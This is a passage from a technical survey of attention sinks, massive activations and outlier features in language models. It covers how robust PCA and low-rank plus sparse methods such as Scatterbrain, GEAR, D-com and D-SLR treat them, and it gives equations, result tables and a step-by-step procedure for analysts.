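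De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found a modest preference for the standard coordinates in 12 models from six families. They matched each channel of one model with the most correlated channel of another and tested the match on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original channels and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the original channels did better in all 12 pairs. The original channels also aligned better with brain scans of people reading and, in most models, with linguistic features such as grammatical correctness. But the best rotation the researchers could find did much better than the original channels.

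The preference was nearly absent before training and grew during it, so it is mostly learned. De Varda and colleagues also mention Adam as a possible source. They excluded the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because their huge norms had inflated the results. Outlier features could still contribute to the gap if the channels kept their original scales during the rotation. A random rotation mixes a high-variance channel into every new axis, where it can mask the other channels' signals. Standardising the channels before rotating them would separate this effect from a preference that all channels share.

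These findings conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest. Oskin shows that a model can work equally well in many coordinate systems, while de Varda and colleagues show that ordinary training slightly favours one of them. PCP relies only on the second result, and the outliers are much stronger evidence for it than a correlation gap of 0.02. The activations are sparse in the coordinates in which the model was trained, though the optimiser may contribute more to this than the task does. An analyst should therefore undo the rotation before running PCP on a checkpoint rotated for low-precision use.

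## Attention sinks as a column of the attention matrix

Rotating the residual stream leaves every attention weight unchanged, because the model computes the same queries and keys. The attention matrix therefore has no arbitrary axes. Its rows and columns both represent tokens, so PCP can use its entries directly. An attention sink is a column with large values in most rows. Its shape resembles a constant outlier feature more than a massive activation, and the PCP objective is exactly the same whether the column is assigned to L or S.

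### Sink score and sink rate

Each head has its own T × T attention matrix A, with rows that sum to one and zeros above the diagonal. Gu and colleagues average token j's column over the tokens that can see it, which gives the sink score. The sink rate is the share of the model's n heads whose score exceeds the threshold of 0.3:

$$\alpha_j^{(h)}=\frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T}A_{ij}^{(h)},\qquad \text{sink rate}_j=\frac1n\sum_{h=1}^{n}\mathbb 1\big[\alpha_j^{(h)}>0.3\big].$$

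Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide by T instead of T − j + 1 and compute the rate separately for each layer. The two scores agree for the first token but not for later ones. If token 33 of 64 receives all the attention of every token that can attend to it, its score is 1 when dividing by T − j + 1 and 0.5 when dividing by T.

The mask raises the first token's score even in a head without a sink. If each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the first token's score is the average of 1, 1/2, …, 1/T. This average is 0.074 for 64 tokens but exceeds 0.3 for nine or fewer. Scores are therefore comparable only at a fixed length, and Gu and colleagues use 64 tokens. The table gives their sink rates for the first token.

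| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The sink also appears in random text, so it hardly depends on meaning. In three models, it disappears when all tokens are the same. Every token then has the same hidden state, with massive activations, so no column stands out. In GPT-2, the first token is still distinct, probably because the model adds a learned position vector to each token.

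### The discovery in streaming inference

Xiao and colleagues came across sinks in 2023 while trying to run models on very long texts. A model can save memory by storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, but this failed as soon as the first token dropped out. On a long book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60.

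The softmax explains the collapse. If the first token has weight s, removing its key multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − s), or 10 when s = 0.9. The heads then add far more of the other tokens' values than they did in training.

The resulting method, StreamingLLM, keeps four initial tokens and a sliding window of recent ones. It ran stably on texts of up to four million tokens and was up to 22.2 times faster than recomputing the window for each new token. Keeping one initial token cut Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 3,360 to 11.88, and keeping four cut it to 9.59. Xiao and colleagues suspected that models use several tokens as sinks because their training texts have no consistent first token. When they trained a model of 160 million parameters with the same learnable token at the start of every text, that token alone was enough.

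### A key that attracts and a value that adds little

To test what a sink requires, Gu and colleagues added an artificial key to models with about 60 million parameters. They fixed its value vector at zero, so attending to it added nothing to the head's output. The artificial key became a sink in 73% of heads, the first token's sink rate fell from 18% to zero, and the loss barely changed. Adding a value vector without a key had almost no effect on the first token. They conclude that the sink acts as a key bias that absorbs excess attention.

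They also found that constraining the row sums makes sinks more common. Models with sigmoid attention had a sink rate of 30% when each row was scaled to sum to one. Without that scaling, the rate was 0.4% and the loss was slightly lower. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* disagrees with the emphasis on softmax and attributes sinks to the first token's collapse into a nearly fixed direction. The two explanations seem compatible, because normalisation leaves a head with surplus attention and the fixed direction makes the first token an easy place to put it. In LLaMA-3-8B, removing the feed-forward update that produces the first token's spike also removed the sinks, although models can form sinks without spikes.

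The fixed direction matters because of how a head computes keys. RMSNorm turns a spike row into a nearly constant vector $\tilde h$ with only a few large entries, so its key is approximately

$$k\approx\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\tilde h_c\,w_c,$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the set of spike channels and $w_c$ is row c of the key matrix $W_K$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that such keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to ordinary keys, and these heads have a sink. In others, the queries are about equally far from both, and no sink forms. The separation is easier in a larger space. In their 7-billion-parameter models, raising the head dimension from 8 to 128 increased the sink rate from 4% to 46%.

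An attention sink can have a short key vector. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in LLaMA-3-8B is much shorter than average, but its cosine similarity with the queries is high enough to keep their dot products large. The first token's value vector is also much shorter than average. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found the same difference in value length, and a slightly negative cosine similarity between the sink's value vector and the others.

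Let $s_i=A_{i1}$ be the weight that token i gives to the first token. The head's output for any later token is then exactly

$$y_i=s_iv_1+(1-s_i)\sum_{j\ge2}\tilde A_{ij}v_j,\qquad \tilde A_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{1-s_i}.$$

If $v_1$ is close to zero, the sink just scales the rest of the output by $1-s_i$. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) calls this factor an implicit gate. A head can be almost off for one token, with $s_i$ close to 1, and active for the next.

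A tall column does not always mean that a head is idle. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. In DINOv2-G, one group of sinks had value norms below a fifth of the usual size, while another had ordinary norms and broadcast nearly the same vector to all patches. Zeroing the values of the first group had little effect on the final representations, but removing the second group's contribution had a larger effect. The attention matrix alone is not enough to tell the two kinds apart.

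### An exact tie

Suppose that every token gives the first token the same weight s. This column contributes

$$s\,\mathbf 1e_1^\top$$

to A, where **1** is again a column of ones and $e_1$ picks out the first position. The matrix has rank one. Its left singular vector is perfectly flat, while its right singular vector has a single nonzero entry and is as concentrated as possible. As a candidate for L it has μ = T, or 4,096 for a text of 4,096 tokens. As a candidate for S it fills an entire column, which the deterministic guarantees don't allow.

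The PCP objective doesn't resolve the matter. Since A is square, the standard weight is $\lambda=1/\sqrt T$, and the two options cost

$$\text{in }L:\quad s\sqrt T,\qquad\qquad \text{in }S:\quad \frac{sT}{\sqrt T}=s\sqrt T.$$

The tie holds for a full column of an attention matrix at every s and every text length, whereas a channel in an activation matrix ties only if the text has at least as many tokens as the model has channels. A slightly larger λ would put the column in L, and a slightly smaller one would put it in S.

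If A is transposed so that its columns become the possible outliers, outlier pursuit would treat the sink as an outlier. The standard weight for one outlier is 3/7, so a column of length ℓ adds 3ℓ/7 to the objective as an outlier and ℓ as part of L. The recovery guarantee still requires the rest of A to be low-rank, which fails for a head whose tokens mostly attend to themselves or their neighbours.

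### Uneven weights, the mask and the rest of the matrix

Real sink columns are uneven, which makes S cheaper than L, as it does for an outlier feature. But part of the tie survives. If the smallest entry of a column x is m, one can move any constant c between 0 and m from every entry of S to L without changing the total:

$$c\sqrt T+\frac{\lVert x\rVert_1-cT}{\sqrt T}=\frac{\lVert x\rVert_1}{\sqrt T}.$$

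Suppose half of 4,096 tokens give the sink a weight of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Placing the column in S adds 32 to the PCP objective, while placing it in L adds about 41. Putting a constant 0.1 in L and the remainder in S also adds 32. PCP therefore puts the variation in S, but the constant part can go in either matrix without changing the objective.

The causal mask hardly affects a sink at the first token, where it only forces the top entry to be 1. It matters more for later sinks, because tokens before the sink can't attend to it, so the column's smallest entry is zero. If a sink in the middle of the text receives equal weight from every token that can attend to it, its penalty in S is only 0.71 times its penalty in L, so the two are no longer equal.

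These comparisons treat the column alone, and the rest of the matrix can change the answer. Let s = 0.5 and T = 4,096, and consider two ways of using the other half of the attention:

- Each token attends to itself. The diagonal costs 32 in S and 2,048 in L, so it belongs in S. The column remains almost tied, since putting it in either part gives a total of 64, within about 0.01% of the optimum.
- Each token attends evenly to all tokens, ignoring the mask. Every row of A is then the same, and A has rank one. Putting all of it in L costs 32.01, while keeping the sink column in S costs 32.5, so PCP puts the sink in L.

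A sink therefore tends to end up in L when the rest of the attention also follows a pattern shared by all rows. The second case is an idealisation, because the mask leaves early tokens with fewer tokens to attend to.

### Scatterbrain and later approximations

Computing all T² entries of A takes a lot of compute for long texts, and two families of methods avoid it. Sparse methods compute only the entries they expect to be large, while low-rank methods replace A with a product of two thin matrices. Chen, Dao and colleagues (2021) combined the two approaches in *Scatterbrain*. They found that robust PCA, which splits a matrix into a sparse part and a low-rank part, approximated attention matrices from a small text classifier better than a sparse or a low-rank matrix alone. The improvement was greatest, with up to 95% less error, when attention was neither sharply concentrated nor widely spread.

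Robust PCA is too slow and needs the full matrix, which the approximation is meant to avoid computing. Scatterbrain first builds a low-rank estimate from random features of the queries and keys. It then uses hashing to find query–key pairs that are likely to have large weights, computes those entries exactly, and stores their difference from the low-rank estimate in S so that they aren't counted twice. On average, its error was within 20% of robust PCA's, and it ran about 100,000 times as fast.

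The next table shows the results of replacing the attention in a trained image classifier without retraining it.

| Attention | ImageNet accuracy | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 81.7% | – |
| Sparse (SMYRF) | 79.8% | 11.4% |
| Low-rank (Performer) | 80.1% | 7.5% |
| Sum of the two | 79.7% | 12.6% |
| Scatterbrain | 80.7% | 5.3% |

Replacing full attention with Scatterbrain reduced attention memory by up to 98%. For language models trained from scratch on WikiText-103, perplexity was 26.7 with Scatterbrain, 27.7 with a sparse method and 25.3 with full attention.

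Scatterbrain predates the term "attention sink" and doesn't treat the sink column separately. Its theory assumes many small clusters of similar tokens, so no token is important to all the others. In a head with a sink, the sink's key points in roughly the same direction as most queries, so hashing would probably select much of the column and put it in the sparse part, S. But Chen, Dao and colleagues also mention global tokens, which every token can attend to, as a possible low-rank component. The same column could therefore belong to either the sparse or the low-rank part.

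Later methods also assign large entries to S. *SLA* (2025) examined Wan2.1, a video generator, and found that the largest 8% of attention weights had about as high a rank as the full matrix, while the other 92% had very low rank. In a sink head, by contrast, the largest weights can lie in a single column, which has rank one. *ELSAA* (2026) shows that the sparse part's contribution to the rank depends on how many nonzero entries one can choose with no two in the same row or column. For a sink column, that number is one, however long the text is.

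*RoPeSLR* (2026) points out that cutting out the large entries leaves zeros in the remaining matrix, which a low-rank fit then has to reproduce. The method instead fits L to the other entries only and uses S to correct the rest, much as Scatterbrain does. Removing a sink column avoids this problem, since a column of zeros can't raise the rank.

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, does treat the first column separately, but subtracts $\mathbf 1e_1^\top$ from every attention matrix whether or not the head has a sink. The mask justifies this choice. The first token can attend only to itself, so $P=\mathbf 1e_1^\top$ satisfies AP = PA = P, and repeated mixing by the same matrix splits exactly:

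$$A^k=P+(A-P)^k.$$

This separation helps in studying how differences between tokens survive repeated mixing. It doesn't isolate the sink, because subtracting P from a head without a sink leaves a column of values near −1. Li measured how strongly A − P can amplify differences before they die out. In 99.7% of Llama-3-8B's heads, this amplification was significantly lower than after shuffling the weights within each row. Clamping three massive-activation channels removed the sink and raised the amplification from 1.4 to 7.4.

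*Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis* (2024) applies PCP to the key vectors, before the attention matrix is computed. The sink token is then a row of the key matrix instead of a column of the attention matrix, which breaks the tie between S and L. With 4,096 tokens and 128 dimensions per head, the penalty for placing a single row in S is at most 0.18 times the penalty for placing it in L.

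### What a low-rank fit measures

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* argues that concentrated attention implies a low-rank attention matrix and less varied aggregation. The exact rank doesn't fall, however. A causal attention matrix is triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, which are positive because they are softmax weights. The determinant is therefore never zero and the matrix always has full rank T, so the concentration can show only in its singular values.

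An attention sink shows up in the largest singular value of the attention matrix, but not in the eigenvalues. In a head with a constant sink weight $s$, the largest singular value is at least $s\sqrt T$ for a text of $T$ tokens. In a head that spreads attention evenly, it stays below 2 however long the text is. The causal mask makes the matrix triangular, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, and the largest is always 1 because the first token can attend only to itself.

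The top-component share $p_1$ therefore depends mainly on the sink. Let q be the sum of the squared weights $\tilde A_{ij}$ in a row, which is 1 if the remaining attention goes to one token and 0.1 if it is spread evenly over ten. For a long text in which s and q are the same in every row,

$$p_1\ge\frac{s^2}{s^2+(1-s)^2q}.$$

| Sink weight s | Remaining attention on one token | Spread over ten tokens |
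|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

At s = 0.8, a rank-one fit explains at least 94% of the squared weights, even if each token sends the rest of its attention somewhere different. The fit measures how much attention the head doesn't use and gives almost no information about how the head connects the other tokens. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) reports that the singular values fall off quickly before the softmax normalises the rows and more slowly afterwards, so the fit also depends on which matrix is used.

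An approximation can also fit A well but fit the head's output AV poorly. Suppose again that s = 0.8, that the rest of the attention goes to one other token, and that the sink's value vector is a twentieth as long as the others. The sink column accounts for 94% of the squared weights but, if the value vectors are perpendicular, only about 4% of the squared output. *Sparse Attention Is Matrix Approximation, Not Choosing from a Bag of Values* (2026) argues generally that an approximation should preserve AV, and gives an example in which a column with much less attention matters more.

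The sink sometimes remains visible in the attention output. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, model it as a rank-one component of the output, using an approximation in which all value vectors are equally large on average, although measured value vectors for sink tokens are short. In a model with about a billion parameters, they nevertheless found that the leading direction of a layer's attention output across tokens often aligned with the columns that received the most attention on average over the layer's heads. They centred the output first, which removes the contribution of a perfectly even column, so the alignment must come from differences in how much attention the tokens give to those columns, as expected if the sink acts as a gate.

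An analyst can study how a head connects ordinary tokens by storing the sink weights $s_i$ separately, deleting the first row and column, and decomposing the rest. Rescaling the remaining rows to sum to one gives every token equal influence, but in a row with $s_i=0.99$ it multiplies the remaining weights by 100, even though the head contributes almost nothing there. Leaving the rows unscaled keeps such tokens from dominating the fit.

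## Systems that set outliers aside before a low-rank fit

Engineers who compress language models run into the same extreme values as analysts, and several of their systems already split a matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part. The sparse part consists of whole channels in *D-com* (Tahmasebi, Pelluer and Kwon, 2025), single entries in *GEAR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and whole rows in *D-SLR* (Szolnoky, 2026).

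| System | Matrix | Sparse part | What the low-rank part fits | Is the sparse part exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-com | Inputs to a layer | Channels | The other channels | No, it gets its own low-rank factors |
| GEAR | Stored keys and values | Entries | The rounding error | Yes, in 16 bits |
| D-SLR | Any matrix | Rows | The other rows | Yes |

### Recovery and approximation

PCP and outlier pursuit are methods for recovering the one true pair L and S behind M, which is why their guarantees require incoherence.

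The three systems in the table only approximate M. They can use any L and S that take little memory or computation and leave a small error M − L − S. The pair doesn't have to be unique, so the systems need no incoherence condition.

A matrix with a single nonzero entry is easy to approximate, but its true L and S can't be recovered from the matrix alone, because either part can hold the entry without error. Storing the entry in L takes T + d numbers, while storing it in S takes one number and its position. S is therefore the better choice for storage, whether the entry is an error or essential to the model. Similarly, putting all of the earlier matrix of ones with a zero column in L approximates it perfectly but doesn't recover the true L and S.

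A system that compresses well by setting outliers aside is therefore only weak evidence that the outliers belong in S.

### Channels: D-com

A model's weights are fixed, so one can factorise them in advance. Activations change with every text, so D-com has to factorise them while the model runs. It replaces the T × d input X of a layer with a product of rank r. Multiplying by a weight matrix W then becomes

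$$XW\approx U\Sigma\,(V^\top W).$$

W multiplies only the r rows of $V^\top$, instead of T rows. For 4,096 tokens and r = 20, this makes the multiplication about 205 times smaller. The result is still in factored form, so the next multiplication can use it directly.

Tahmasebi and colleagues compute the factors by Lanczos iteration, which builds up the leading singular vectors one step at a time. The method starts with a vector in channel space, multiplies it by X to get a vector with one entry per token, then multiplies by $X^\top$ to return to channel space, and repeats. At each step, it makes the new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After a few steps, a small matrix summarises how X acts on these vectors, and its SVD gives approximate singular values and vectors for X. The iteration finds large, well-separated singular values first, so a dominant spike would use up one of the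 few available directions.

Outliers in LLaMA-2-7B were observed to cluster in certain channels and a few tokens. The system extracts whole channels because extracting single entries and recording their positions would take too long at run time. For each layer, it counts the entries in each channel that exceed a threshold chosen in advance from sample texts. It extracts between 2.12% and 5.05% of activations, with an average of 3.02%. The extracted channels also go through a low-rank factorisation, separately from the others.

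The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and on WikiText-2. All the compressed versions extract outlier channels.

| Layers factorised | Rank | Accuracy | Perplexity | Runtime saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.8% | 11.57 | – |
| 4 | 20 | 72.7% | 13.81 | 8% |
| 10 | 1 | 57.6% | 47.20 | 26% |
| 10 | 10 | 63.0% | 28.76 | 24% |
| 10 | 20 | 70.2% | 17.03 | 22% |
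| All 32 | 1 | 26.6% | 168,218 | 65% |

Tahmasebi and colleagues recommend ten layers at rank 20. They describe the loss of quality as small, but perplexity rises by 47%.

The 22% saving also depends on a chip that exists only as a design, and its speed is an estimate from a performance model. On an ordinary GPU, the factorisation takes 103.7 seconds, almost as long as the 122 seconds the unmodified model needs for the whole test. On the proposed chip, it would take 13.0 seconds and run in parallel with the rest of the model, so it would add nothing to the total time.

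They varied the share of extracted channels, with four factorised layers, to measure the effect of extraction. Extracting about 3% of channels considerably improved quality, and going beyond 5% added little. They show the results as curves without listing the values.

Part of the improvement may come from using more directions. If each group of channels gets a rank-r approximation, the combined approximation can have rank 2r. A truncated SVD of rank 2r would leave no more squared error, although it would require a third more numbers when T = d. The comparison therefore doesn't show that outlier channels must be treated separately. Separate treatment may still help, because squared error is a poor measure of how approximation errors affect the model's output, and a separate fit reserves some directions for the smaller channels.

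It is also unclear whether D-com extracts the spike channels. In LLaMA-2-7B, each of these channels has only two massive activations per text, and Tahmasebi and colleagues don't specify how many large entries a channel must have before D-com extracts it.

*OffQ* (2026) instead treats outliers as low-rank. It finds that they are dominated by a single direction shared across layers, tokens and positions. It computes this direction by PCA on only the most extreme tokens, then rotates the activations so that the direction becomes its own channel, which leaves the other channels largely free of outliers. A single dominant direction fits the finding that a feed-forward block writes the spikes as one fixed pattern multiplied by a number for each token.

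### Entries: GEAR

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This key-value (KV) cache can take more memory than the model. Kang and colleagues cite a 180 GB cache for a model with 30 billion parameters processing 128 texts of 1,024 tokens at once.

Quantisation shrinks the cache by rounding each number to one of a few levels. With 2 bits, each group of entries has four equally spaced levels from its minimum to its maximum. If the entries lie between −1 and 1, the levels are 0.67 apart. Adding one entry of 20 to the group widens the spacing to 7, so all the ordinary entries round to −1.

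GEAR compresses a matrix X of keys or values in three steps:

1. It moves the largest 1% and the smallest 1% of the entries in each key channel, or in each token's value vector, to S.
2. It quantises X − S, which gives a rounded matrix $\hat D$.
3. For each attention head, it fits a matrix of rank 4 to the remaining error $X-S-\hat D$. These matrices together form L.

L therefore approximates the rounding error rather than the keys and values, so its rank does not indicate their rank. S takes a fixed 2% of entries, even from a channel without outliers. Alternating between the three parts could reduce the error further, but Kang and colleagues rejected this as too slow.

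In the second step, X − S contains zeros where the outliers were, and these zeros can widen the range just as the outliers did. If the ordinary entries of a key channel lie between 19 and 21, including the zeros increases the spacing between levels from 0.67 to 7. An implementation should therefore take the minimum and maximum from the ordinary entries only.

Kang and colleagues tested each term on GSM8K with 2-bit caches. The models had to write out their reasoning, so small errors could accumulate over many tokens.

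| Cache | Size | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 100% | 54.2% | 30.3% | 42.8% |
| Quantised only | 21.5% | 30.2% | 16.6% | 23.4% |
| With S | 24.5% | 36.0% | 18.2% | 37.6% |
| With L | 23.4% | 53.0% | 26.6% | 39.3% |
| With both | 27.4% | 54.6% | 30.3% | 43.1% |

L alone restores between 73% and 95% of the lost accuracy. S takes more memory and restores only 12% in LLaMA-2-13B and 24% in LLaMA-3-8B, but 73% in Mistral-7B.

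One reason may be that L can repair some of the damage from outliers. In the example with an entry of 20, every ordinary entry rounds to −1. If those entries average zero, the errors average 1. A constant error down a channel has rank one, so L can restore the channel's average without S.

Using both L and S isn't always better than using L alone. On LongBench, a set of 21 long-text tasks, LLaMA-2-7B scored 26.82 with an uncompressed cache, 27.90 with L alone and 25.48 with both. Most of the speed gain comes from quantisation. The quantised cache without either term was about 4.5 times as fast as the uncompressed one, and the highest reported speed-up, 5.07 times, was for the version without S.

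These results concern outliers in keys and values, which differ from massive activations. The model computes keys and values after normalisation has shrunk the massive activations in each row to an ordinary size.

Later methods have mostly moved on from GEAR's combination:

- *InnerQ* (2026) points out that GEAR's low-rank step slows the model down.
- *KV-COBRA* (2026) chooses the rank and the number of bits together, whereas GEAR fixes both in advance.
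- *Quality Recovery for Quantized KV Caches via Low-Rank Attention Adaptation* (2026) leaves the cache alone and adjusts the model's query, key and value weights to absorb part of the error.

*Read What Matters* (2026) lists KIVI, KVQuant and TurboQuant as the main methods that use a fixed number of bits. KIVI quantises keys by channel and values by token, and Kang and colleagues used it as the 2-bit quantiser in their tests. KVQuant stores outlier entries separately. TurboQuant rotates the vectors before quantising them, which spreads the outliers over all the channels (*UltraQuant*, 2026).

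Setting outliers aside remains useful at moderate compression. The survey *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) concludes that 4-bit caches lose almost no quality once keys are grouped per channel and outliers are stored separately. 2-bit caches also need a layout suited to their structure and a window of recent tokens at full precision.

The same split works on weights. Zhang and Papyan (2024), in *OATS*, approximate a weight matrix W by minimising

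$$\lVert WD-S-L\rVert_F^2$$

with limits on the rank of L and the number of nonzero entries in S. The diagonal matrix D contains the norm of each input channel, so weights that read from outlier features count for more. They alternate between a truncated SVD for L and keeping the largest remaining entries for S. When they removed 40% of the parameters from Phi-3 Mini, perplexity was 11.50 with the scaling and 18.34 without it. S contains weights here, and the activations affect only the scaling.

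### Rows: D-SLR

Szolnoky starts from the problem of minimising $\lVert M-L-S\rVert_F^2$ when L has rank at most r and S has at most k nonzero rows. L and S can both contribute to the same row in this problem, but D-SLR either stores each row exactly or approximates it with L. This restriction doesn't increase the smallest possible error.

To see why, write

$$\tau_r(X)=\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i(X)^2$$

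for the squared error that remains after the best rank-r approximation of X. Take any L and S that meet the limits. Let K be a set of k rows that includes every nonzero row of S, and let B be the other rows. Since S is zero on B,

$$\lVert M-L-S\rVert_F^2\ \ge\ \lVert M_B-L_B\rVert_F^2\ \ge\ \tau_r(M_B).$$

The first step drops the error on K, which can't be negative. The second holds because removing rows can't raise the rank of L, and no matrix of rank r approximates $M_B$ with less error than $\tau_r(M_B)$. D-SLR reaches this error by storing the rows in K and fitting a truncated SVD to the rows in B. Its best solution is therefore as good as the best solution with overlap.

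D-SLR also needs fewer numbers. L doesn't have to cover the stored rows, so for a T × d matrix the cost falls from $kd+r(T+d)$ to

$$kd+r(T-k+d),$$

a saving of rk. With k = 0, D-SLR is an ordinary truncated SVD.

The argument doesn't work if S consists of individual entries, because setting one entry of L to zero can raise its rank. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix of ones has rank one, but setting one entry to zero raises its rank to two.

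### Two lower bounds on the error

Finding the best k rows to store would mean trying every possible set. Szolnoky instead derives two lower bounds that hold for any choice of rows.

The first uses the rank of S, which is at most k. L + S therefore has rank at most r + k, so the error is at least $\tau_{r+k}(M)$.

The second bound uses the row lengths. A row's squared distance from any r-dimensional subspace is at most its squared length, so leaving out k rows lowers the total squared distance by at most $R_k$, the sum of the k largest squared row lengths. The total over all rows is at least $\tau_r(M)$ for every subspace, so the error is at least $\tau_r(M)-R_k$.

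Each bound can be exact for a matrix on which the other is too loose to be useful. The first line of the table uses the earlier matrix, which has one row of length 1,000 and 999 rows of length 10, all perpendicular to each other. The second line uses a matrix with 1,000 rows of length 10, 50 along each of 20 perpendicular directions.

| Matrix | r | k | Rank bound | Row-length bound | Smallest error |
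|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long row | 10 | 1 | 98,900 | below 0 | 98,900 |
| Twenty directions | 10 | 10 | 0 | 49,000 | 49,000 |

A massive activation usually makes the row-length bound useless, because the square of one spike can exceed the entire remaining error. Szolnoky avoids this by dividing the rows into blocks and adding up a bound for each, so that a block of long rows no longer cancels the contribution of the others. The sum is a valid bound because a shared L can't fit a block better than the block's own best rank-r approximation.

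The bounds also give a certificate for a finished solution, which is a limit on how much any other solution could improve on it. Szolnoky scores a solution by its squared error plus a penalty for each stored number, and the bounds limit how low this score can be for every r and k. The certificate requires no assumptions about M, unlike the recovery guarantee of outlier pursuit. A certificate of zero proves that no solution of the same kind has a lower score at that penalty, but it doesn't prove that L is the true low-rank part.

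### Three SVDs and the embedding tables

D-SLR avoids a separate fit for every r and k. It computes one SVD of M and flags the half of the rows that a rank-15 approximation fits worst. A second SVD, of the unflagged rows only, gives directions that the outliers haven't distorted. For each rank r, the algorithm measures how much of each row lies outside the first r directions and sorts the rows from most to least. The first k rows are the candidates to store, so one sort covers every k. After choosing r and k, the algorithm stores those k rows and computes a third SVD of the others.

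On 945 synthetic matrices, Szolnoky counted how often each method came within 1% of the best score that any of them reached.

| Method | Within 1% of the best | Cost in SVDs of M |
|---|---|---|
| D-SLR | 100% | 2.5 |
| D-SLR without flagging | 61% | 2.9 |
| Outlier pursuit, tuned | 94% | 98 |
| Storing the longest rows | 19% | 0.8 |
| Truncated SVD | 16% | 0.3 |

In the median case, the simple bounds allowed a possible improvement of 32% over D-SLR's score, while the block-wise bounds reduced this to 1.7%.

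The test on language models used the embedding tables of Gemma 3 270M and Llama 3.2 1B, which have one row per vocabulary item. Szolnoky weighted the error so that it roughly predicts the increase in the model's loss. With half of the Gemma table's parameters, D-SLR changed about a tenth as many next-token predictions as a truncated SVD, and with 90% it changed none. It also beat the truncated SVD on the Llama table at every size tested. Outlier pursuit came close to D-SLR on the Gemma table at most sizes, but took about 70 minutes instead of one.

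Storing the longest weighted rows matched D-SLR at small sizes and did slightly worse at large ones. Frequent tokens tend to have long rows after the weighting, so length is a better criterion for choosing which rows to store here than in the synthetic tests.

Szolnoky did not test D-SLR on hidden activations, where the gains would probably be smaller. For small r and k, raising the rank by one takes about as much space as storing 1 + T/d rows. That is 411 rows for the Gemma table, which has 262,144 rows and 640 columns, but only two for a text of 4,096 tokens in a model with 4,096 channels.

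Suppose such a text has one spike row that is perpendicular to the others. Storing that row separately and using rank 10 for the rest gives the same error as a truncated SVD of rank 11, but requires only 4.6% fewer numbers. With two parallel spike rows the difference almost disappears, and with three the SVD requires fewer numbers, because one direction covers the spikes in all of them. Approximating a massive activation therefore requires little more than one extra component. The activation does far more harm when an analyst interprets the components or uses explained variance to choose how many to keep.

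### No direct test of robust PCA on activations

No published study appears to have run PCP or outlier pursuit on the hidden activations of a trained language model. Szolnoky ran outlier pursuit on an embedding table, which contains weights rather than activations. *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis* comes closer by solving PCP inside the attention block, but it does so to protect the model from corrupted data. It treats the sparse component S as corruption, whereas LLaMA-2-7B depends on its massive activations, and zeroing them ruins the model.

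A direct test would need a known L, which real activations don't provide. One could add an artificial low-rank matrix to real activations and check whether PCP recovers it, both with the spikes present and with them replaced by ordinary values.

### A procedure for analysts

1. Choose the tokens and the layer, and note whether the matrix comes from before or after RMSNorm. Divide the length of every row by the median length. A few rows with ratios far above the rest are probably spike tokens, and one or two entries should then account for most of their squared length.

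2. Set these rows aside and compute the channel norms from the others. Otherwise, a single spike can make its whole channel look like an outlier feature. Subtract each channel's median first, so that only channels that vary between tokens stand out.

3. Choose the form of S from the table below, and decide whether the aim is recovery or approximation.

| What the norms show | Form of S | Fit |
|---|---|---|
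| A few long rows | Rows | Truncated SVD of the other rows, or outlier pursuit if the outliers are hard to identify |
| A few long rows whose other entries matter | Entries | PCP or stable PCP, or a low-rank fit that treats the known spikes as missing |
| A few long channels | Channels | A separate fit for these channels, or standardisation of all channels |
| No clear outliers | None | Truncated SVD |

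4. Fit the model. For recovery, check how concentrated the singular vectors of L are and whether the result survives a change in λ. For approximation, compare the error with that of a truncated SVD that uses equally many numbers. When running the language model on the result, add S back.

5. Report $p_1$ and the entropy with and without S, along with the size of S and its share of the sum of squares.

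The median is important in the first step because a threshold based on the mean and standard deviation can miss long rows. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) uses such a threshold on weight matrices, flagging rows and columns whose norms are more than four standard deviations above the mean. This rule can fail on activations because long rows also inflate the standard deviation. If a fraction p of the rows are equally long and the others are negligible, each long row lies $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean, which exceeds 4 only if p is below 1/17. In a ten-token text, even one long row makes p equal to 1/10, so the rule can never flag a row.

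As an example of the last step, *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) computes two spectral measures before and after limiting the five highest-variance channels to three standard deviations. The highest-variance channel accounted for about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five for about 19%.

This kind of limit would be too weak for massive activations. If 1% of the tokens have a spike of 3,000 in the same channel, the channel's standard deviation is about 300, and limiting the values to three standard deviations still leaves spikes of about 900. Removing the spike rows before computing the standard deviation avoids this.

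## Models trained without massive activations

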